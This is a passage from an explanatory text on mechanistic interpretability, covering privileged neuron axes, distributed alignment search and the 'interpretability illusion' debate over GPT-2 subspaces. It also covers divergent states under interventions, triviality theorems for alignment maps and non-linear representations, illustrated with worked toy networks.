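Neuroscientists describe a neuron's tuning by the stimuli that make it respond. Many standard methods for comparing brains with networks ignore tuning and compare only the geometry of the whole population's responses. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) explain the difference with two measures. Let *X* and *Y* be tables of responses from two systems, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron. One measure finds the rotation *Q* that minimizes the difference between *X* and *YQ*. A stricter measure lets *Q* only reorder the neurons. They extended the stricter measure to systems with different numbers of neurons by letting one neuron partially match several others.

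The measures give different results when the 20-degree network is compared with one whose two neurons copy the two inputs. Rotating one network's responses can make them identical to the other's, but reordering its neurons cannot. If tuning were arbitrary, separate brains or networks would typically differ in this way, and their neurons would match no better than chance.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found instead that the axes were consistent between individuals and between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives. The axes also agreed between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. Khosla and colleagues report that the axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the neurons that read from them.

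Non-linear functions may explain the consistency. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. At every layer tested, networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. This fits the hypothesis, but their measure of alignment also depends on the geometry of the population. Networks pushed away from the reference may have lost useful geometry as well as useful axes.

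The evidence from brains is also mixed. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that different people's brains share many dimensions of visual information, but that only the strongest few appear in corresponding places. The rest line up only after each person's data are rotated separately, which suggests that most shared dimensions have no common anatomical location. These results come from brain scans, which average over many cells, so they do not directly contradict consistent tuning in single neurons.

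Consistent tuning makes neurons better candidates for parts, because it is a reason to prefer their axes that doesn't depend on one researcher's method. But a neuron's axis is a subspace, so the finding is only a reason to prefer some subspaces over others. It leaves open whether subspaces that aren't aligned with the neurons' axes can be parts too.

### The claim of a neuron at each layer

The table summarises how much the architecture of a transformer favours single neurons or entries.

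| Place in a transformer | Rotations that leave the computation unchanged | Claim of a single neuron or entry |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any, if all blocks share it | No better than any other direction |
| Values inside an attention head | Any within the head | None, although the head has one |
| Queries and keys inside a head | Any that turns both together; far fewer if position is encoded in pairs of entries | Weak, and better for the pairs |
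| Feed-forward neurons with ReLU | Only reordering | Good, since each performs its own step |

The first row makes one result from the previous section surprising. When the variable was a city's continent, the entries that Mueller and colleagues selected from Llama's residual stream did almost as well as the DAS subspace. Training may have partly aligned this variable with the entries, or a large enough selection of entries may capture most of almost any subspace. One could distinguish these explanations by rotating the model at random and selecting entries again. The DAS subspace would keep its score, while the score for entries should fall clearly if the alignment had mattered.

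The last row supports treating neurons as parts that perform an operation, not as parts that represent a variable. Each hidden neuron in the equality network applied a non-linear function, but the network's variables matched subspaces far better than any group of neurons that Geiger and colleagues tested. Feed-forward neurons in language models are also often polysemantic. A mechanist can therefore count these neurons as parts that carry out steps in the computation, but will often need subspaces to describe the information that passes between them.

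## Whether the network itself uses the subspace that was found

Describing a layer's information as subspaces helps a mechanist only if the network uses those subspaces. The fifth condition on the checklist for parts requires a part to function under the conditions in which the phenomenon normally occurs, and an interchange intervention is not a normal condition. The swap may activate a pathway to the output that the network never uses otherwise. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that this happens in real language models, and they call the result an interpretability illusion.

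### A swap that works through an idle neuron

A network with one input *x*, three hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the problem. Neurons 1 and 2 both copy the input and neuron 3 stays at zero, so the layer's activation vector is *h* = (*x*, *x*, 0). The output is *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2*h*<sub>3</sub>, which equals *x*. Neuron 1 carries the input to the output. Neuron 2 has the same value, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues would call it causally disconnected. They would call neuron 3 dormant, because changing it would change the output, but its value is always zero.

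Suppose a researcher swaps activity from *x* = 3 into *x* = 1 along the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between neurons 2 and 3. The base is (1, 1, 0) and the source is (3, 3, 0). Their difference is (2, 2, 0), and its component along the chosen direction is (0, 1, 1). Adding this component to the base gives (1, 2, 1), so the output becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The swap turns a difference in neuron 2, which doesn't affect the output, into activity in neuron 3, which does.

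The result holds for any *x* and *x*′, because swapping from *x*′ into *x* gives (*x*, (*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2), and the output is *x* + (*x*′ − *x*) = *x*′. The direction therefore has perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

| Swap from *x* = 3 into *x* = 1 | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Neurons 2 and 3 together | (1, 3, 0) | 1 |
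| Direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Direction (0, 1, −1) | (1, 2, −1) | −1 |

Swapping activity along the direction (0, 1, 1), which involves only neurons 2 and 3, raises the output by 2. Swapping all the activity of those two neurons leaves the output unchanged, because the change along the perpendicular direction (0, 1, −1) lowers it by 2. The table fits both the description that neurons 2 and 3 are idle and the description that they contain two active subspaces whose effects always cancel.

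### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "After Ann and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to", which should end with "Ann". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model completes such sentences. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add information to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this information to pick out the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 appeared to contribute very little.

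Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find two directions for the name's position, one among that block's neurons and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. This preference is a difference in log-odds, averaging about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. If a swap removes more than 100 percent of it, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

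The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the DAS direction that lies in these dimensions and repeated the swap. For the direction found in the residual stream, they removed the part that three later heads do not read when choosing a name.

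| Swap | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the feed-forward neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward results resemble the three-neuron example. A direction inside the block has a considerable effect, but most of that effect depends on activity that the rest of the network does not use, and swapping the entire block has no effect. Overfitting does not explain this, because Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with new names and new wording. They also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. A block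 with random weights has not learned anything about names, so finding such a direction is very weak evidence that the original block has learned anything about them.

The direction in the residual stream held up much better. It also resembled a direction that Makelov and colleagues had found another way, by calculating which change in the stream would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The checklist's third condition requires this kind of independent detection. DAS can thus find a direction that the model uses, and Makelov and colleagues recommend running it at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which all information at that point in the text must pass through.

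Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with stored facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Swapping along one direction in a feed-forward block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's unread part. They then showed that every such swap corresponds to a small edit of the block's weights that has the same effect at that word. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues had earlier been able to edit facts in layers where the model did not seem to store them. Successfully editing a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores it there.

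### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that a direction in a distributed representation normally has a part that later layers don't read, because the activity that inputs produce need not stay within the dimensions those layers read. Good directions would therefore also fail a test that removes the unread part.

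The three-neuron network illustrates their objection. Its output depends on the layer only through the component along (1, 0, 2). The axis of neuron 1, (1, 0, 0), splits into (0.2, 0, 0.4) along that line and a remainder of (0.8, 0, −0.4) that doesn't affect the output. Swapping along the first piece alone, as Wu and colleagues do, preserves 20 percent of the effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3. The same calculation preserves 40 percent of the effect of the suspect direction (0, 1, 1), which therefore does better on the test than neuron 1, the one everybody accepts.

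The 20 percent depends on leaving the piece at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code stretches it back to length 1. This removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. After stretching, both pieces are the same direction, (1, 0, 2)/√5, and swapping along it gives an output of 3. With or without the stretching, the test gives no reason to prefer neuron 1 to the suspect direction.

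Rotating the axes shows why. On perpendicular axes along (0, 1, 1), (2, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), the layer's activity is 0.71*x*, 1.22*x* and 0, and the output multiplies these coordinates by 1.41, 0 and 1.73. The first axis, the suspect direction, now carries the input to the output, while the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. Neuron 1 is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes, which was the original objection to the suspect direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in a network like this. Nothing in a purely linear layer favours the neurons' axes, so calling one direction real and the other an illusion is arbitrary.

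In GPT-2, by contrast, the residual stream bypasses the feed-forward block. In the example, let neuron 1 stand for the stream and neurons 2 and 3 for the block. The rotation that made the suspect direction seem acceptable now mixes the block with the stream. Makelov and colleagues object to such mixing because heads and feed-forward blocks do noticeably different jobs. Another reason to avoid it is that the block applies a non-linear function to its neurons and the stream does not.

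Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has settled what counts as the true explanation of a network, and that the block might contain two real subspaces that cancel. They consider the second possibility unlikely, because their argument implies that almost any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream will contain such a direction, whatever the block's weights. Researchers usually find that a task depends on only a few components, so it would be surprising if all these blocks took part in every task.

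Wu and colleagues also regard the search for the feed-forward direction as a failure, because the direction switched 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent right. They add that a swap can remove half of a preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. Makelov and colleagues think partial effects matter because several components usually share a signal, and three components with an effect of this size would be enough to switch the answer. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may represent nothing more general than "give the other answer".

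Wu and colleagues ran their own search on GPT-2 Small and got almost the same results, with an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the feed-forward neurons. The two groups mostly disagree about interpretation, and Geiger is an author of both Wu and colleagues' paper and the conference version of the original, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Wu and colleagues are right that a direction is not an illusion just because the network does not read part of it. The worse problem for the feed-forward direction is that swapping the whole block has no comparable effect, which is good evidence that GPT-2 does not normally use that direction to choose the name.

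### What counts as setting a variable

This dispute reflects a broader problem. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that a causal model predicts what will happen if someone sets a variable, but does not specify which actions count as setting it. They imagine Sofia, who believes that A causes B, and Omar, who tests this by changing B. Sofia predicts that A will stay the same. When A changes, she replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well, so the experiment doesn't count. If she always answers this way, no result can refute her. The paper proves that under such a rule, every model that fits the passive observations passes every test.

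DAS comes close to this circularity because it selects a subspace where swaps have the predicted effects. It avoids circularity by fixing the subspace before testing it on new inputs, where the prediction can fail. But a researcher must still decide whether a swap counts as setting the variable if it produces an otherwise impossible state, such as (1, 2, 1). If it does count, the suspect direction passes perfectly. If only states that some input produces are allowed, even the swap of neuron 1 fails, because no input produces (3, 1, 0). A useful rule must permit some unnatural states and exclude others, and researchers should state it before they see the results.

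### Harmless and harmful unnatural states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to draw that line, but first shows how common unnatural states are. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc, 1.41*r* from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states will eventually produce a state outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured such departures, which they call divergence, in experiments with DAS, sparse autoencoders and a method that adds the average difference between two classes.

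Divergence is harmless to many claims if later computations are unaffected by it. If a weight matrix *W* and a change *v* satisfy *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so adding *v* to the state *h* doesn't alter the result. The state (3, 1, 0) is harmless in this way because it is unnatural only in its value for neuron 2, which no later computation uses.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive for natural inputs. They built a small network with three ReLU units that outputs "A" if any of them is active. Inputs from class A activate only the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B states makes the network output "A", as expected, in both cases tested, but in one of them it does so only through the third unit, which natural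 inputs never activate.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context signal that can make the network answer "C". With the weights they chose, no natural input leads to "C" unless the signal exceeds 1.25, but after the same intervention a signal of just over 0.75 is enough. Researchers can't test every context, and one who tested only signals up to 0.75 would miss this effect.

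Grant and colleagues emphasize that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. In the three-neuron network, (1, 2, 1) differs from the natural state for an input of 3 by (2, 1, −1), a difference that does not affect the output. The divergence is therefore harmless to the claim that the layer passes a value of 3 to the output, but it undermines the claim that neuron 3 helps carry this value when nobody intervenes.

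Their remedy is to penalize unnatural states during the search. For each swap, they average natural states that have the values the variables should have afterwards. If this average is *c* and the state after the swap is *ĥ*, the penalty is

½‖*ĥ* − *c*‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *c*),

which is low when the two are close together and point the same way. They add a multiple of this penalty to the usual DAS loss. In the price-checking experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, a small multiple reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

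Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the variables' subspaces, using artificial data with ten classes. They measured divergence by earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. The distance was 0.032 with the ordinary DAS loss and 0.007 with the penalty alone, and IIA was above 99 percent in both cases. Rotations learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of the search. These are simple artificial tasks, and Grant and colleagues caution that less divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

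Keeping states natural also doesn't ensure that the network uses everything in the subspace. In the three-neuron network, the original penalty would favour the direction (1, 1, 0), since swapping along it gives the natural state (3, 3, 0). This direction avoids the dormant neuron 3, but half of it is neuron 2, which has no effect on the output. A researcher who wanted only the part the network uses would still have to find out which neurons affect the output.

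### Comparing a direction with the whole state

The tables for the three-neuron network and for GPT-2 both include a swap of the whole state at the site, which involves no learning. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this swap as a general reference for what the network itself does there. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let *w* list how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, a swap along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the output by (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ), while swapping the whole state changes it by *w* · Δ.

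Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way. For neurons 2 and 3 of the example, Δ = (2, 0) and *w* = (0, 2). The whole has no effect, but the direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 2, the largest possible. A search that optimizes for larger effects will tend to find such halfway directions.

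The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, rewards larger effects in this way. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 90 tasks and 14 language models, starting with the last state before the output. Swapping that whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some single direction clearly could. Its typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that the search aimed to match the effect of changing the input, the result was typically within 3 percent of that effect, so the excess came mostly from the cross-entropy loss.

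The results were similar inside six smaller models, where DAS moved the output significantly further than swapping the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one task with movie reviews, swapping the whole state at a verb had 9 percent of the effect of changing the input, while swapping only a DAS direction there had 86 percent. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another site in the layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent.

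This comparison is a good way to detect a route that the search has created, but a direction can have a larger effect than the whole state and still be one the network uses. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction removed 140.7 percent of the preference and the whole stream removed 123.6 percent, yet other evidence indicates that the model uses that direction. The comparison is also fair only if the swap should produce the source's own answer. In the multiple-choice task described earlier, replacing the position of the answer should give a letter from the base question, but replacing the whole state also brings in the source's letters, so DAS should do better than the whole-state swap.

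### Isolation, controls and new kinds of input

RAVEL, a benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues and the source of the earlier questions about cities, tests whether a subspace is specific to one attribute. It scores whether the intended change occurs, such as moving Paris to Asia, and whether other attributes stay the same, so a subspace that turns Paris into Tokyo scores badly. This tests the fourth condition on the checklist, that researchers can change one part while holding the others fixed. It is weaker evidence for the fifth, because an artificial route could also affect only one attribute. Testing on new examples does not settle the matter either. On RAVEL's test prompts, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a larger effect than changing the whole input in 223 of the 224 cases where a larger effect was clearly possible.

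Control tasks show how much a search can achieve when there is nothing to find. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them for probes, which are trained to read variables from a layer. They assigned random labels to words and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. If a probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success is largely due to its own capacity to learn. For interventions, researchers can run the search on a network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues' search failed this control with a random feed-forward block, as did Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, which reached more than 80 percent IIA in untrained models. Ordinary DAS, however, passed it in the small equality networks.

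Another test is whether a variable helps predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. In a 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues used internal variables to predict whether language models would answer correctly. Variables with a causal role in the models' behaviour gave better predictions on new kinds of input than features chosen without regard to causes. One of their methods reads the variables' values during ordinary runs, so its success cannot come from a state that an intervention created. Prediction alone would still not rule out neuron 2 in the example, which matches the output perfectly because it always copies neuron 1, unless a new kind of input made the two neurons differ.

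### From an effect to a role in a mechanism

Even if a subspace passes all these tests, its role in the network may be unknown. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude from different results. If a probe can read a variable from a layer, the information is present, but the network may not use it. If changing the information changes later states or behaviour in the expected way, that is evidence that the network uses it, but not yet evidence of a particular role, because an intervention also disturbs everything that depends on its target. In zebra finches, for example, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The immediate disruption reflects the effect on other circuits as well as the region's own function.

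Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a role by stating the proposed operation and deriving what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. The position direction in GPT-2's residual stream comes close to meeting this standard. If it determines which name later heads attend to, then earlier heads should write to it, the later heads should read it, and changing it should redirect their attention. Makelov and colleagues found that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it, and that the later heads' attention is most sensitive to a direction close to it. An IIA score alone would have shown only that changing the direction changes the answer.

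Researchers can also find out how the roles fit together by disturbing several components in different combinations. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which neuroscientists briefly silenced a motor area in mice preparing to move. When they silenced it in one half of the brain, its preparatory activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have revealed this, and researchers who swap one subspace at a time could miss a similar arrangement in a network.

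## What happens when any re-description is allowed

To find the subspaces described so far, researchers rotate a layer's axes, but causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, even one that bends or scrambles the space of activation vectors. Sutter and colleagues prove that if every invertible map is acceptable, even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm is almost no evidence of how the network works. This is a problem for mechanists who no longer require parts to be groups of neurons and may see no reason to require flat subspaces instead.

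### Five assumptions and a lookup table

The theorem covers any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended.
2. Different inputs always put each layer into different states.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state from which the network clearly prefers that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
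5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every layer has an invertible map that makes the network respond to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts. The conditions are fairly easy to meet. The first holds for texts and digital images. A transformer with random initial weights meets the second with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. A language model with a very large vocabulary can fail the third in theory, but in practice such models seem able to produce every token. None of the five conditions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

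The proof in effect constructs a lookup table. It gives every naturally occurring state new coordinates, each of which identifies the state on its own. There are enough real numbers to do this for any list of inputs. Any coordinate then determines the value of every variable. A swap combines some coordinates from the source with the rest from the base, and the result matches no natural state. The map can therefore assign it to any unused state from which the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer. Such states never run out, because a small enough change to one of them leaves the answer the same.

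The 20-degree network, which answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1, is small enough to write the table out. An odd algorithm for the same task has one variable, which records whether the inputs match. It answers "true" if they match and the first input is 1. Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0). Swapping in the variable's value from the source changes it to "match", and the first input is still 1, so the algorithm predicts "true", although both pairs give "false" on their own. No rotation can reproduce this, because swapping along a single line can raise the sum of the two neurons to at most about 1.35, and a "true" answer requires more than 1.8.

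A lookup table avoids this difficulty. We can number the four natural states from 1 to 4 in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), and use each state's number as both of its new coordinates. The first coordinate carries the variable and the second carries everything else. Swapping the first coordinate from state 1 into state 2 gives (1, 2), which no input produces, so the map can send it to activities of 1 and 1. These sum to 2, and the network answers "true". The table shows the answer the algorithm predicts for each swap.

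| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 1, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | false (natural) | false | false | false |
| 1, 0 | true | false (natural) | false | true |
| 0, 1 | false | false | false (natural) | false |
| 1, 1 | true | false | false | true (natural) |

The network already gets the four natural cases right because it solves the task. The map assigns each of the other 12 cases its own unused state that gives the required answer, and Sutter and colleagues show how to extend such a map to all remaining states. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then perfect, even though the network never compares its inputs. Someone testing a different algorithm for the task could fill in the same table differently. The map is clearly gerrymandered, which the sixth condition on the checklist for parts rules out.

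### Matches in untrained networks

An alignment map may exist even if it cannot be learned from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, built from invertible neural networks, and compared them with rotations.

They began with the equality task, in which a small network is given two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the fit with the natural algorithm was good in the first layer and much worse in the third, as in the original experiments on distributed alignment search (DAS). That difference had seemed to show where in the network the two comparisons were available. With the flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer showed this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not determine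 where the network represents each variable. The flexible maps also reached more than 80 percent IIA in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

For one algorithm, whose only variable is the identity of the first object, no kind of map raised IIA much above 50 percent. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists if the network meets the conditions, and the network apparently does, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs produced the same state. A flexible map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99 percent on those examples, but when trained on 1.28 million it could not exceed 55 percent even on its training examples. The map was probably too small to memorize that many.

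Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The models read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, like the one about Ann and Paul in the previous section, and had to choose between the two names. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps also matched the algorithm to the models with 31 million and 70 million. The match was perfect in untrained models of all four sizes. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

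The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map, with eight layers, had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training. Rotations reached nearly perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned a little of the task.

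A further experiment used different names for training and testing the map. Even a complex map now failed in the untrained model, while in the trained model the flexible map still matched perfectly and the rotation did fairly well. The untrained model's earlier perfect score had apparently depended on particular names, much as the lookup table depends on particular inputs.

### Rocks, walls and separate components

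Philosophers faced this problem long before anyone aligned algorithms with language models. The mathematical theory of computation describes abstract machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that this theory does not settle what makes a physical object implement one. If running the right program is enough to have a mind, it matters a great deal which objects run which programs.

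Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose the machine goes through states A, B and A in three minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so one can label its state A in the first minute, B in the second and A again in the third. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, discusses this alongside John Searle's similar 1992 claim that a wall implements the word processor WordStar. If both are right, a rock and a person have the same functional organization.

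Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do, whereas a real implementation must also match what the machine would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers also replaces the machine's single overall state with a list of values. A separate component of the physical system must realize each value, and the components must affect one another as the values do.

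Sutter and colleagues' maps appear to satisfy these demands. Each variable has its own coordinate, and the coordinates respond correctly to swaps that never happen in ordinary use. Geiger and colleagues, in their philosophical paper on computational explanation, therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Chalmers's demand could still exclude the maps if separate components had to be separate regions or sets of neurons, because each new coordinate generally depends on the whole layer. But this reading would also exclude the two slanted lines that carry the inputs in the 20-degree network. A mechanist who wants to keep those lines and reject the lookup table needs another criterion.

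### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under translation, relative to a suitable class of maps. They are inclined to keep this definition even when the class includes every invertible map, in which case a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They deny only that every true implementation claim explains much.

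They accept so much because they take causal explanation to be about control. If we can use a map to find which changes to the network will produce each effect that the algorithm predicts, we can answer every question that arises from the algorithm about what would happen if things were different. We can also use the map to change one variable without changing the others, which meets the fourth condition on the checklist for parts. A critic who says that the network does not "really" run the algorithm must appeal to something other than control.

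Their own example shows how strange the results can be. A circuit solves the equality task with two intermediate units. The first registers whether the left pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit depends on it. The second computes the final answer directly from both pairs, and the output copies it. No unit separately registers whether the right pair matches, but one can work this out from the two units together, because the right pair matches exactly when the units agree. Under this re-description, the circuit implements the natural algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results.

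To set the algorithm's left-hand variable to "match", one must set the first unit to "match" and also replace the second unit's rule so that it compares only the right pair. Setting the first unit alone has no effect on the output. Philosophers call the state or structure that carries a content its vehicle. In a network that DAS has analysed, the vehicle could be a region of the layer's state space, such as all the points on one side of a plane. Geiger and colleagues argue that no set of points can be the vehicle for "the left pair matches" in this circuit, and that we have to think of the vehicle as the operation that puts the circuit into the relevant condition.

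An experimenter carries out this kind of operation from outside, and the circuit does not perform it when solving the task. The operation is therefore very unlikely to meet the fifth condition on the checklist, which requires a part to do its work under normal conditions. It also isn't located in a set of units or in a subspace. One can therefore accept that the circuit implements the algorithm and still deny that the algorithm's variables correspond to parts of the circuit.

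Geiger and colleagues think the missing element is usually prediction. Researchers usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of answers, and the task itself often has no sharp limits. Suppose a child solves the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we can expect success with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. We can't expect this of the single-step circuit, because its second unit would need a new rule for the whole combination. Their match on the old cases does not reveal this difference in how they would extend to new ones.

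### Codes that are not straight

The most common restriction on alignment maps is linearity, which the linear representation hypothesis would justify if it were true. The hypothesis has considerable support. Researchers have used linear methods to find variables for features such as sentiment, truthfulness, factual recall and the state of a board game, but most of this work assumed linearity from the start. Sutter and colleagues therefore ask what such studies can teach us about the hypothesis.

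Róbert Csordás and colleagues found the clearest counterexample in 2024, when they trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running state. According to Geiger and colleagues, the direction of a vector in this state encodes which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. For example, if the first position has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, the sequence A, B, A becomes 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. No subspace belongs to the second position, because a symbol lies along the same line wherever it occurs. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because finding the second symbol requires removing the largest contribution, like an outer layer, and examining what is left.

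No rotation can separate the positions, but the code is orderly and the network uses it to repeat a sequence. A rule that accepted only linear subspaces as parts would leave out the variables that explain how the network does this.

Circular codes are a weaker objection. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. No single line can represent the day, since swapping only the horizontal coordinate between Monday and Thursday will usually give a point off the circle. But the circle lies in a plane, and swapping both coordinates replaces one day with the other. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found numbers arranged along a helix, which also fits in a subspace of a few dimensions. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the linear representation hypothesis always allowed for features with several dimensions. These codes do show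 that a subspace can be too coarse a description, because most points in the plane, including the centre of the circle, don't represent any day.

Some apparent counterexamples may result from a poor choice of variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello and concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found a linear representation by asking whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The two descriptions are equivalent if one knows whose turn it is, but the model represented only the description relative to the current player linearly.

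Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But they expect researchers to need more complicated shapes, and cite 2026 work by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues and by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues on the geometry that models learn. The onion codes already show that parts need not be linear. Linearity is better treated as a hypothesis about particular networks, which may be true of most variables in large language models and false elsewhere.

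### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't compute. This requires only two directions in a layer, one that separates the inputs in some respect and one that changes the output when an experimenter pushes activity along it. A linear map can combine the two into one variable even if they are unrelated in the network's normal operation.

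Their example is a false grammar rule in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A hypothetical model has one coordinate for the subject's gender, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and another for number, −2 for singular and 2 for plural. The verb depends only on number. We can re-describe the states by keeping gender and replacing number with number minus twice gender. "The man" then changes from (−1, −2) to (−1, 0), and "the woman" from (1, −2) to (1, −4). Swapping the first new coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 0). In the original coordinates, this is (1, 2). Its number coordinate has the plural value, so the model continues with "are", as the false rule predicts.

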